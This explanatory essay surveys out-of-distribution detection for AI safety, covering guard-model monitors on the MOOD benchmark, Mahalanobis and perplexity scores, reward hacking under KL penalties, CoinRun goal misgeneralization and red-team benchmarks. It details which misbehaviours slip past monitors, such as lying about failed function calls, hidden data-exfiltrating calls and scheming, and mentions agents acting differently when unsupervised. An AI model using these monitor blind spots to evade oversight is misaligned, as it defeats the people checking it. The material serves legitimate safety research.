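Almost every long prompt a language model receives is new as a string of words. Even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10²⁰ possible prompts of twenty words, far more than the trillions of words in a large training set. Yet models answer most new prompts well. If someone invents a six-legged otter that eats glass and asks how to build a cage for it, a good model will advise against glass windows because the otter could eat them. So absence from the training data can't be what makes text OOD. There is also no list of classes for the text to fall outside, as there was for the kangaroo.

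One alternative is to call text OOD when it is so unusual that the model responds unreasonably. For example, a model that gives sensible advice about everyday moral dilemmas may give an absurd answer to a contrived one. But applying this definition requires knowing that the model has failed, and a monitor has to flag the input before anyone knows that.

Perplexity seems to offer a way out, because a language model can compute it for any text. The model reads text as tokens (words or word fragments) and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For *n* tokens,

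perplexity = exp( average of −ln *p*(token | earlier tokens) over the *n* tokens )

A perplexity of 8 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of 1/8 under the model, the same as if each had been one of eight equally likely options. High perplexity therefore means that the text was improbable under the model, which is roughly what "unusual" already meant, and the model may still handle the text well. Low perplexity doesn't show that a prompt is normal. If a prompt repeats the word "lantern" a thousand times, with a surprisal (negative log probability) of 10 nats for the first and 0.01 for each of the others, the average is 0.02 nats and the perplexity is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. Similarly, the images with the highest likelihoods under Glow are flat-coloured.

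Safety researchers mostly choose a particular collection of ordinary conversations and measure how far a new conversation is from that collection, rather than from the training data as a whole.

### An early detector for strange requests

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers had produced two collections of conversations. In one they asked an assistant for help with ordinary tasks, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers fitted the detector to activations from the first collection only, then tested whether it could recognise prompts from the second.

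Its score is a difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances:

score(*x*) = D²(*x*) − D²_diag(*x*)

The first distance uses the full covariance matrix, while the second keeps only the variances, as if the features were uncorrelated. In the earlier example of height and arm span, the tall person with short arms scores 80 − 8 = 72, and the tall person with long arms scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8. The score is therefore high for unusual combinations of features. A feature uncorrelated with all the others adds the same amount to both distances, so it doesn't affect the score, however extreme its value.

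The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Smaller models did worse. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised the large model's AUROC to 0.94. With the same ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger reached without them.

These figures measure how well the detector separates two collections that differ in more than harmfulness. Bai and colleagues present the method as a way to reject strange or harmful requests, and a strange but harmless request would presumably score high too. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the method's particular formula in preliminary experiments and dropped it because the ordinary Mahalanobis distance worked better.

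### The MOOD benchmark

Guard models are classifiers that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. They are difficult to test on unfamiliar misbehaviour because their developers train them on large collections of known failures and may soon add any new failure that researchers find. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) got around this by training their own monitors on data that leaves out several known failures. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

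The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from data that Bai and colleagues collected. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was.

Four of the seven held-out kinds of misbehaviour involve unfamiliar prompts. One test set contains jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and another contains programming requests that the assistant answers with insecure code. The other two involve function calls, the commands an assistant sends to other software. In one, the assistant pretends that a missing or failed function worked, and in the other it secretly makes a call nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger. The remaining three kinds involve familiar prompts but unfamiliar replies. The assistant flatters the user extravagantly, steers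 the user into self-damaging behaviour, or reasons privately about how to cause harm without being noticed.

Feng and colleagues checked that the training data lacked these failures by giving a judge model a description of each test set's defining property. The judge found the property in at least 92.8% of the test conversations it checked. It found the property in at most 4% of the training conversations, except for controlling behaviour, which it found in 7.8% of the guard models' training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to errors by the judge. But the guard model detected controlling behaviour best, which would make sense if some of those matches were real.

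Each monitor's threshold lets 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceed it, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard model's activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. The perplexity score comes from a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations. A weighted sum combines the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

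They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations flagged) on in-distribution conversations, so they used no examples of the seven new kinds to choose it. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
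| Missing or failed functions | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| In-distribution unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the in-distribution row, so they overstate how well the monitors detect new misbehaviour. Over the seven new kinds alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both scores. The highest recall that any tested method achieved on insecure code or either kind of deception about function calls was 14.7%, for hidden calls, from a model prompted to grade conversations against written principles.

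Loosening the guard model's threshold improves recall about as much as adding Mahalanobis distance. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, close to its recall with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. At 0.5%, adding one or both OOD scores raised recall by only 1.2 to 2.3 points. Two of the published tables give different figures for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance at 1% (44.8% and 43.1%), so differences of a point or two between detectors mean little.

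Feng and colleagues emphasise that adding OOD detection helped more than using a model twenty times larger, which holds for the Qwen2.5 family but not for Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. In Gemma 2, the smallest monitor with both scores reached 34.8%, while the largest guard model reached 40.4% alone and 40.8% with both scores. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model.

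More varied training data is an alternative, but it helped unevenly. With six of the seven kinds added to the training data, recall on the seventh rose from 37% to 82% when it was scheming, but reached only 2% when it was insecure code.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. At the same threshold, the Mahalanobis monitor caught 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. Here the distance mostly measured the language of the conversation, because translation moves the activations a long way while leaving the meaning almost unchanged. A security hole in otherwise ordinary code hardly moves the activations.

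The guard model had a perfect record, but every Swahili conversation in the test was safe, so a model that could not read Swahili and labelled everything safe would have done equally well.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut its false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples are enough because a covariance matrix is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose the detector has 10,000 training conversations, and Swahili text is 100 standard deviations from the mean in one direction. That direction adds 100² = 10,000 to the squared distance. Twenty Swahili examples are only 0.2% of the data, but they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + 0.002 × 100² = 21, so it then adds only about 475 to the squared distance.

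This deliberately uses the masking effect that outliers have on a Mahalanobis detector. It has the same drawback, because harmful conversations in Swahili also stand out less. The benchmark contains no such conversations, so it can't measure how much the 20 examples reduce protection against them.

Feng and colleagues accept that OOD detectors raise false alarms on inputs that are new but harmless. They reply that developers can check these inputs and add them to the training data, and that some false alarms may be worth tolerating to catch a catastrophic failure. The Swahili result supports the first point for a difference that a reviewer can recognise and name at once. It is much weaker evidence for harmless inputs that differ in thousands of small ways, or for conversations that are hard to judge as harmless or not.

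Another option is to detect unfamiliar inputs separately from unsafe ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds Lee and colleagues' basic detector to a guard model, with safe and unsafe as the two classes, so it flags only inputs that are far from both. A flag therefore means only that the guard model's own label may be unreliable.

### Short anomalies in long conversations

Perplexity failed on function calls for a different reason. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the function returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Only a few words are wrong, and they have little effect on the score because it averages surprise over the whole conversation.

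Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens. The lie takes up 10 of them, at 8 nats of surprise each, and the rest average 2 nats. The lie raises the overall average from 2 to 2.12 nats and the perplexity from 7.4 to 8.3. Ordinary conversations could easily differ by that much. Now suppose the assistant instead writes 150 tokens of flattery at 3.5 nats each. Each token is less surprising than those in the lie, but the average rises to 2.45 nats and the perplexity to 11.6.

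The results fit this account. Adding perplexity to the guard model raised recall on extreme flattery from 49.9% to 58.6%, but reduced it to 0.1% on both kinds of deception about function calls. The Mahalanobis detector did worse with averaging too. Its mean recall was 39.3% when Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, and 44.8% when they used only the last token. However, the last token also has the advantage that the guard model learned to classify from it.

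An average measures how much of a conversation is unusual, so it can miss a conversation that is dangerous because of one sentence. Using the highest surprise instead would make the lie visible again, but one rare surname or typing error could then determine the score, which is the same weakness that the maximum causes in Hausdorff distance.

### Monitors that learn only from safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Trust The Typical*, they argue that a monitor should learn what acceptable prompts look like and treat any large deviation as a possible threat. Their system, T3, uses no harmful examples. It converts each prompt into numbers with three text-embedding models and measures how well the prompt fits among its neighbours in a collection of about 40,000 safe prompts. At the threshold that catches 95% of the offensive messages in the OffensEval benchmark,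 T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. The researchers also report that T3 works consistently in more than 14 languages after training only on English.

A difference between the tests may explain why the multilingual result seems to contradict the Swahili one. In T3's evaluation, the harmful prompts come from the benchmark and the safe ones from a held-out part of the safe collection, so a detector that flagged everything not in English would do very well on the foreign-language tests. OffensEval has a milder version of the same problem, since it consists of social media posts while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant. Better evidence for T3 comes from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where it produced 75% fewer false refusals than traditional methods.

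Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested what happens when the safe examples are also unfamiliar. They first fitted several detectors to the activations of six language models on about 206,000 safe examples per model. Mahalanobis distance separated new safe examples from harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. A simple classifier trained on labelled harmful examples scored 0.97 to 0.99.

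They then added harmless text from two sources that were not in the training data. The AUROC of one of their own detectors fell from between 0.76 and 0.94 to between 0.27 and 0.75. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, so a harmful example usually scored as less novel than a harmless one. One of the two sources was the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues, which the 2022 detector had treated as normal.

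Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 for every model. This is a large gain for little labelling, but the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test examples. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the adjusted scores would work on a third kind of harmless text or a new kind of harm.

### Signs of unfamiliar text inside the model

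The detector whose AUROC fell so far does not use raw activations. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. For activations *x*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(W*x* + *b*)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then reconstructs the activations as D*z*. Training minimises ‖*x* − D*z*‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the values in *z*, which keeps most of them at zero. In some of the models that Chen and colleagues used, about 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active at once. People can often interpret individual features as concepts.

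Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that unfamiliar text should activate more features than usual or be harder to reconstruct. They trained a small language model only on simple stories without typing errors, so that any such error would be new to it. Putting an error in every word activated nearly 30% more features. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5% of the words of exam questions cut accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and also increased the number of active features, so novelty and failure rose together in this case.

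Their "energy score" combines the two signs:

score(*x*) = ‖*x* − D*z*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ ln( (1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ )

*s* is the median reconstruction error in training, and *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* is active there. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of ln 99 = 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues' simpler detector does nearly the opposite. It keeps the features most often active in safe text, so a feature that safe text never activates cannot raise the score.

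Suresh and colleagues also compared jailbreaks that worked on Llama with ones it refused. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some gap is almost inevitable because the features were chosen for their correlation with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

It is unclear how much these features add to Mahalanobis distance. For passages with errors in 20% of their words, the energy score had a correlation below 0.09 with Mahalanobis distance, which suggests it measures something different. Johnston and colleagues compared how well detectors performed across tasks and layers, and found a correlation of 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and a count of features never active in trusted data. The two figures are compatible because the first compares scores on individual passages,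 and a feature count may rank passages differently from Mahalanobis distance but still fail on the same tasks.

For those tasks, Johnston and colleagues had fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors were trained on easy questions with trusted names and had to recognise the faulty mode on harder questions with new names. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic, but detection on several other tasks was near chance on Llama. On Mistral, the AUROC was slightly higher when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.83) than a wrong one (0.79). The detector was apparently responding to the unfamiliar context, whether or not the answer was wrong.

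### Doubts about smooth geometry

Distance scores work best if a given distance means roughly the same thing everywhere in the space. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the related assumption that token embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens, lie on a smooth surface. If that surface had *m* dimensions, the number of tokens within a small radius *r* of any token would grow in proportion to *r*^*m*. Doubling the radius would multiply the number of neighbours by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a solid block.

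Robinson and colleagues counted each token's neighbours at increasing radii and looked for sudden changes in the rate of growth. All four models, GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, had tokens where the rate changed too sharply for a smooth, gently curved surface. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. The researchers predict that a prompt containing such a token will get less stable answers than a prompt with the same meaning that avoids it. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities carry through to the model's output.

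This is indirect evidence about safety monitors, which usually measure activations in much later layers. It matters most for neighbour distances, since a fixed radius may contain many alternatives to one token and hardly any to another. A Mahalanobis detector makes a much cruder assumption, that all safe text forms one elliptical cloud. Chen and colleagues found that safe text instead forms clusters, with different features active in different clusters. In three of the models, about 20 directions typically account for 90% of the variation within a cluster. Yet assuming a single cloud worsened detection surprisingly little when the harmless test examples came from familiar sources. Averaged over the five larger models, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.893, and the two detectors designed around the clusters had 0.904 and 0.909.

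## When distance and harm come apart

Even an exact distance between the training and deployment data, with no estimation error and no information lost in the features, would predict harm only under certain conditions.

Under some conditions, the distance between two distributions does limit how much the average harm can rise. If each input causes harm between 0 and 1, a shift from one distribution to the other can raise the average by at most the total variation between them, which is never more than √(KL/2). If harm changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the average can rise by at most L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

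A model's failure rate can rise sharply even when the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment inputs is small. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into 2*n* equal cells. Training inputs are uniform, while deployment inputs have density 1 + *a* in every other cell and 1 − *a* in the rest. Moving the excess probability in each denser cell to the cell next to it turns the deployment distribution into the training one, so the Wasserstein distance is at most *a*/(4*n*). The total variation distance is *a*/2, however narrow the cells are. Suppose *a* is 0.8, there are 2,000 cells, and a model fails in exactly the cells that become more common. Its failure rate rises from 50% to 90%, although the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.0002.

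### Rare outcomes

A limit on average harm can still allow a one-in-a-million catastrophe. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that a small KL divergence or Wasserstein distance does not limit how much worse such rare outcomes can get.

Each input has a risk score, which rises as the model comes closer to failing. Before deployment, the scores follow an exponential distribution, so the share above *t* is e^(−*t*) and one input in N scores above ln N. In deployment, a share 2/N of the inputs follows the same distribution shifted up by *c* = ln N + D. At least two inputs in N then score above *c*, so the score that one input in N exceeds has risen by at least D.

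The distances stay small because so few inputs move. Above *c*, the deployment density is about 1 + 2e^D times the original density, but only about two deployment inputs in N fall there. This gives

KL(deployment‖original) ≤ (3/N) ln(1 + 2e^D)

Wasserstein distance ≤ 2(ln N + D)/N

With N = 1,000,000 and D = 10, the KL divergence is at most about 0.00003 nats and the Wasserstein distance about 0.00005. Stefani and colleagues' aviation procedure rates anything below 0.05 nats as excellent. Yet the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to about 24.5. A batch test would be unlikely to detect the shift, because 98% of batches of 10,000 deployment inputs contain nothing from the shifted copy.

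*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) gives a general formula for how much worse the worst outcomes can get within a given Wasserstein distance of a known distribution. If the distance is at most δ, the average of the worst fraction β of outcomes can rise by up to δ/β. When δ is 0.00005 and β is one in a million, that average can rise by up to 50.

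Measures of the tail alone do better. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if deployment inputs exceed each high score at most ρ times as often as the original inputs do, the one-in-N deployment score is no higher than the original one-in-ρN score. In the example, ρ is about 44,000, which gives a limit of 24.5, the same as the actual value. But estimating ρ that far into the tail requires either examples from it or assumptions about its shape, and a modest evaluation set contains no such examples.

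Even a distance of zero doesn't make the worst case predictable from a small evaluation. In 2025, Erik Jones and others proposed forecasting the worst case by fitting a straight line to the highest risk scores in an evaluation and extending it to the size of the deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they divided the prompts at random, and the forecast from 250 of them was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050.

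Their remedy is to change the model so that its worst scores follow the line. They fine-tuned a small model that had to keep a password secret, with rare, optimised attacks making up 0.32% of the prompts. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they trained the model only to leak less. This works well for known kinds of attack, but the training needs examples of the rare inputs.

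### KL penalties on a model's behaviour

Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far training can change a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to score replies from people's judgements, and a language model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model‖original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is more accurate on replies like those it learned from, so the penalty is meant to keep the language model close to them.

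Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a policy's KL divergence does not limit its expected reward when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above *x* falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−*tx*) with *t* > 0. For any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

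Suppose the original model's replies have a reward above *x* with probability 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1, so the average reward is 2. A new policy raises the probability of rewards above *t* from 1/*t*² to 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is about 22 for any large *t*. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/*t*) × (ln(10*t*) − 1)

or 0.08 nats for *t* = 1,000 and 0.00015 for *t* = 1,000,000. In the second case the policy produces an extreme reply only once in 100,000 times. If the original probability were e^(−*t*) instead, the same change would cost about 10 nats however large *t* was, because extreme rewards would be so rare to begin with.

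Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true value plus error, so extra reward is useful only if it comes from true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the reward can grow without limit while the true value stays no higher than the original model's. They also prove that if value and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy's true value arbitrarily high.

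The reward models tested looked more like the reassuring case. On 16,000 replies written by a Llama model, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha roughly followed a bell curve. A search for token strings with unusually high rewards found that the best were so improbable that producing one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are weak evidence about newer reward models, and the errors probably aren't independent of true value in practice. The theorem shows that the KL penalty doesn't rule out the bad policies, but not that training would find them. A reward with an upper limit would rule them out.

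### A coin in a new place

A small shift can also make an agent competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. The shift is small because the coin occupies far fewer pixels than the background, ground and monsters.

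In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help when a score marked the situation as unusual. An expert agent, trained with the coin in random places, supplied the action whenever the first agent asked. They tried five scores based on the agent's action probabilities, as well as Deep SVDD, which measures how far an observation is from the centre of ordinary observations in a learned feature space.

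Every method did better than never asking for help. But across 1,000 test levels, asking at random did significantly better than the five action-based scores at the same rate of requests, and about as well as Deep SVDD. With the action-based scores, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

The researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which would be impossible in a real deployment, to see how much better a method could do. Both did far better than every other method, but they had learned different rules.

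| What the helper receives | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image of the game | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with only the internal features had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The agent did not need to represent it during training, because running to the wall always worked. A distance computed from those features could not reveal the change, for the same reason that Li and colleagues' classifier could not tell dogs from cats.

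Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and others in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level after the first request. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based detector did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple methods did best. One asks when the agent's most probable action has a low probability, so uncertainty scores have some use here. The other asks with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, the agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 300 in 95%. An agent that finishes a level quickly therefore usually does so without help, while an agent stuck at the wall almost always gets help.

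The fixed-probability rule does not depend on how unusual the level looks. Plaut acknowledges that it works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, a request after a long delay would usually come too late.

Even a precise novelty detector would leave the harder problem of judging whether an action involving a new input is harmful. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. A detector might flag the vase as new, but the training data fit equally well whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral, and the distance to the data is the same in all three cases.

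Changing the training levels can remove the harm without bringing the test inputs much closer to the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with training coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then learned to collect coins anywhere, even far from where they had appeared in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that reduces the problem by training more on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, since these tend to distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one.

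### Large shifts that do no damage

Distance can also be large when nothing is wrong, as with the harmless Swahili conversations that a Mahalanobis monitor flagged. Tests of equal distributions have this problem because they are designed to detect whether two samples differ, regardless of whether the difference is harmful. If a hospital started seeing more patients with easily diagnosed conditions, its data would fail such a test even as its diagnostic model became more accurate.

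Kamulete's *A 10-minute Crash Course* describes D-SOS, an alternative that tests whether the new sample is substantively worse than the old one. The user chooses a score for which higher means worse, such as prediction error, uncertainty or an ordinary OOD score. D-SOS measures how far the new sample's scores exceed the training scores, using a version of AUROC that gives little weight to differences among low-scoring, safe inputs. If the score is prediction error, a shift towards easier cases therefore raises no alarm.

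Kamulete illustrates the method on 150 iris flowers of three species, with four measurements of each flower. When a random third of the flowers served as the new sample, a classifier trained to tell it from the rest found a difference, with a *p*-value of about 0.004. Tests based on prediction error, uncertainty and density found no problem. One random split is weak evidence that the classifier test is too sensitive, because even a correct test would give a *p*-value that low in about one split in 250. Rabanser and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that the official MNIST training and test sets differ, but that the difference does not harm the classifier.

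In the other iris example, Kamulete put the flowers from the densest regions of the data into the new sample. The density score did not flag this sample, as expected, but the tests based on prediction error and uncertainty did. Two of the species overlap where the data are dense, so the new sample included some of the hardest flowers to classify, even though it was closer to the centre of the training data.

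D-SOS is only as good as the chosen score. Prediction error comes closest to measuring harm, but it requires correct answers for the new inputs. OOD scores can be computed without those answers, but they reintroduce the assumption that unusual inputs are dangerous.

### Distances built around the task

The main quantitative reply to these examples is to measure only differences that matter for the task. Shai Ben-David and others developed the best-known version, published in 2010, for classifiers that choose between two labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that a developer might use. The divergence compares how often two of them, *h* and *h*′, disagree in training and in deployment:

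d_H = max over *h*, *h*′ in H of | P_deploy(*h* ≠ *h*′) − P_train(*h* ≠ *h*′) |

(Ben-David and others define it as twice this.) Suppose every classifier in H uses tumour size and ignores image brightness. A new scanner that brightens every image could make the KL divergence infinite, but d_H would stay at zero.

Total variation also limits how far the error rate can rise, but with the new scanner it could be as high as 1, which rules nothing out. The limit based on d_H can be much tighter. Let *h*\* be the classifier in H with the lowest total error on training and deployment data combined, and call this total λ. In deployment, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. The rate of disagreement is at most d_H higher than in training, where they disagree only if at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives

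error_deploy(*h*) ≤ error_train(*h*) + d_H + λ

If the training error is 2%, d_H is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, the deployment error is at most 8%.

The same idea explains CoinRun better than pixel distance does. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall behave almost identically in training, but they disagree much more often when the coin moves, even though the images barely change.

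The terms are hard to know. Estimating d_H takes a sample of deployment inputs, and λ depends on the correct labels for them. People usually assume that λ is small, meaning that some single classifier in H works well in both settings. This assumption fails if the correct answer for the same input has changed, as it might when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

H is also hard to choose for large neural networks. If H is flexible enough, some pair of classifiers disagrees on almost any set of inputs, and d_H approaches the total variation. The limit is then useless whenever training and deployment hardly overlap, even if the model would do well. The formula also gives every error equal weight. In the exponential example, two deployment inputs in a million come from the shifted copy, so d_H is at most 0.000002, however severe the failures they cause.

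### Red-team benchmarks and real prompts

Developers test language models on collections of harmful requests before release, then deploy them to users who mostly ask for something else. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how far two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from 9,089 real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur compared them twice, once using the words in each prompt and once using embeddings from a neural network.

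| Average similarity | By words | By embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real prompts | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to one another as to the real prompts. Any collection of prompts on a single theme, such as cooking, would show a similar gap. Kaur also computed MMD and a Wasserstein distance averaged over single directions. The distances between AdvBench and HarmBench (0.014 to 0.022) were about the same as those between the benchmarks and the real prompts (0.014 to 0.020), so these measures do not separate harmful requests from ordinary ones.

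The gap also does not show that the benchmarks are unsuitable. They imitate attacks, while the LMSYS sample represents ordinary use, so they could be far from ordinary prompts and close to real attacks. Kaur states that the measurements do not bound the benchmarks' distance from real attack traffic, because no large public collection of such traffic appears to exist. Kaur considers building that collection more urgent than enlarging the current benchmarks.

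A clean benchmark result also limits the harm rate in deployment only under an assumption about how deployment prompts differ from the benchmark's. If a model gives no harmful reply to AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the prompts are independent draws, its harm rate on prompts from the same distribution is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But the model might fail on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the benchmark and makes up nearly all deployment traffic, so the result alone places no limit on the harm rate in deployment. If a developer could show that no kind of harmful prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the benchmark, the limit would be 5.7%. Showing this requires knowledge of the attacks, which the distance to ordinary prompts does not provide.

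## The case for qualitative distances

Anyone who knew that the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand wall in training, and would now be somewhere else, could have foreseen the agent's mistake without measuring anything. A qualitative distance is a description of this kind, which states in words which differences separate a new situation from the training ones. The argument for using such descriptions in safety work has two premises and a conclusion:

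1. A model's behaviour in a new situation depends on which features of the situation have changed.
2. A single score combines all the features, so it can be the same for changes that affect behaviour very differently.
3. For safety, a developer should therefore ask first which features differ, and only then how far.

Plaut gives a clear example of the first premise. If an AI agent follows the rules only while someone supervises it, the change that matters is from supervised to unsupervised operation. That change can be tiny when measured as a distance. For example, a 10,000-word log might differ only by a one-line notice that nobody will review the work. The agent needs some such clue because it can't systematically behave differently in two situations that give it identical inputs.

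*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues for the second premise and tests it. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Mahalanobis distance separated five kinds of novel image from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.84. But a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to identify the kind of novelty from the distance alone, was right only 50% of the time. With ImageNet as the training data, it was right 19% of the time, about as often as guessing. On CIFAR-10, mirrored photographs and adversarial examples scored closest to ordinary images, although a mirrored car is still easy to recognise and an adversarial example is designed to make the classifier err.

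The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because it also requires that people can work out which features matter, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar fork

Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise forks, using equal numbers of three-tined and five-tined ones. The training forks have a mean of 4 tines and a standard deviation of 1. The table describes four test forks in words and gives two distances for each, both computed only from the number of tines.

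| Test fork | Relation to the training forks | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tines, similar design | Near the training data | 1 | 0 |
| Four tines | In a gap surrounded by training data | 0 | 1 |
| Six tines | Outside on one crucial dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Two tines, wooden, seen from below against the light | Far outside on many dimensions | 2 | 1 |

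The four-tined fork has the smallest Mahalanobis distance of all, although the training data contains none. The neighbour distance doesn't distinguish the gap within the data from the region beyond it. Each distance is the same for the last two forks, because material, viewpoint and lighting are not among the measured features. Adding these features would raise the last fork's distances, but someone must first identify them as relevant.

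Neither distance determines whether the network will recognize the four-tined fork. It probably will if it has learned that a fork has a handle and several tines, but it may not if it has learned only the two specific shapes.

The descriptions also suggest different remedies. Adding four-tined forks to the training set fills the gap. For six tines, the developer must first decide whether the object should count as a fork. For the last fork, varying material, viewpoint and lighting widely in training would help the network learn to ignore them.

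The same categories apply, more loosely, to an AI system's conduct. A model trained to be helpful and harmless to people may one day have to weigh the interests of animals, which would put it outside its training on one crucial dimension. A chatbot given control of a government would be far outside its training on many dimensions.

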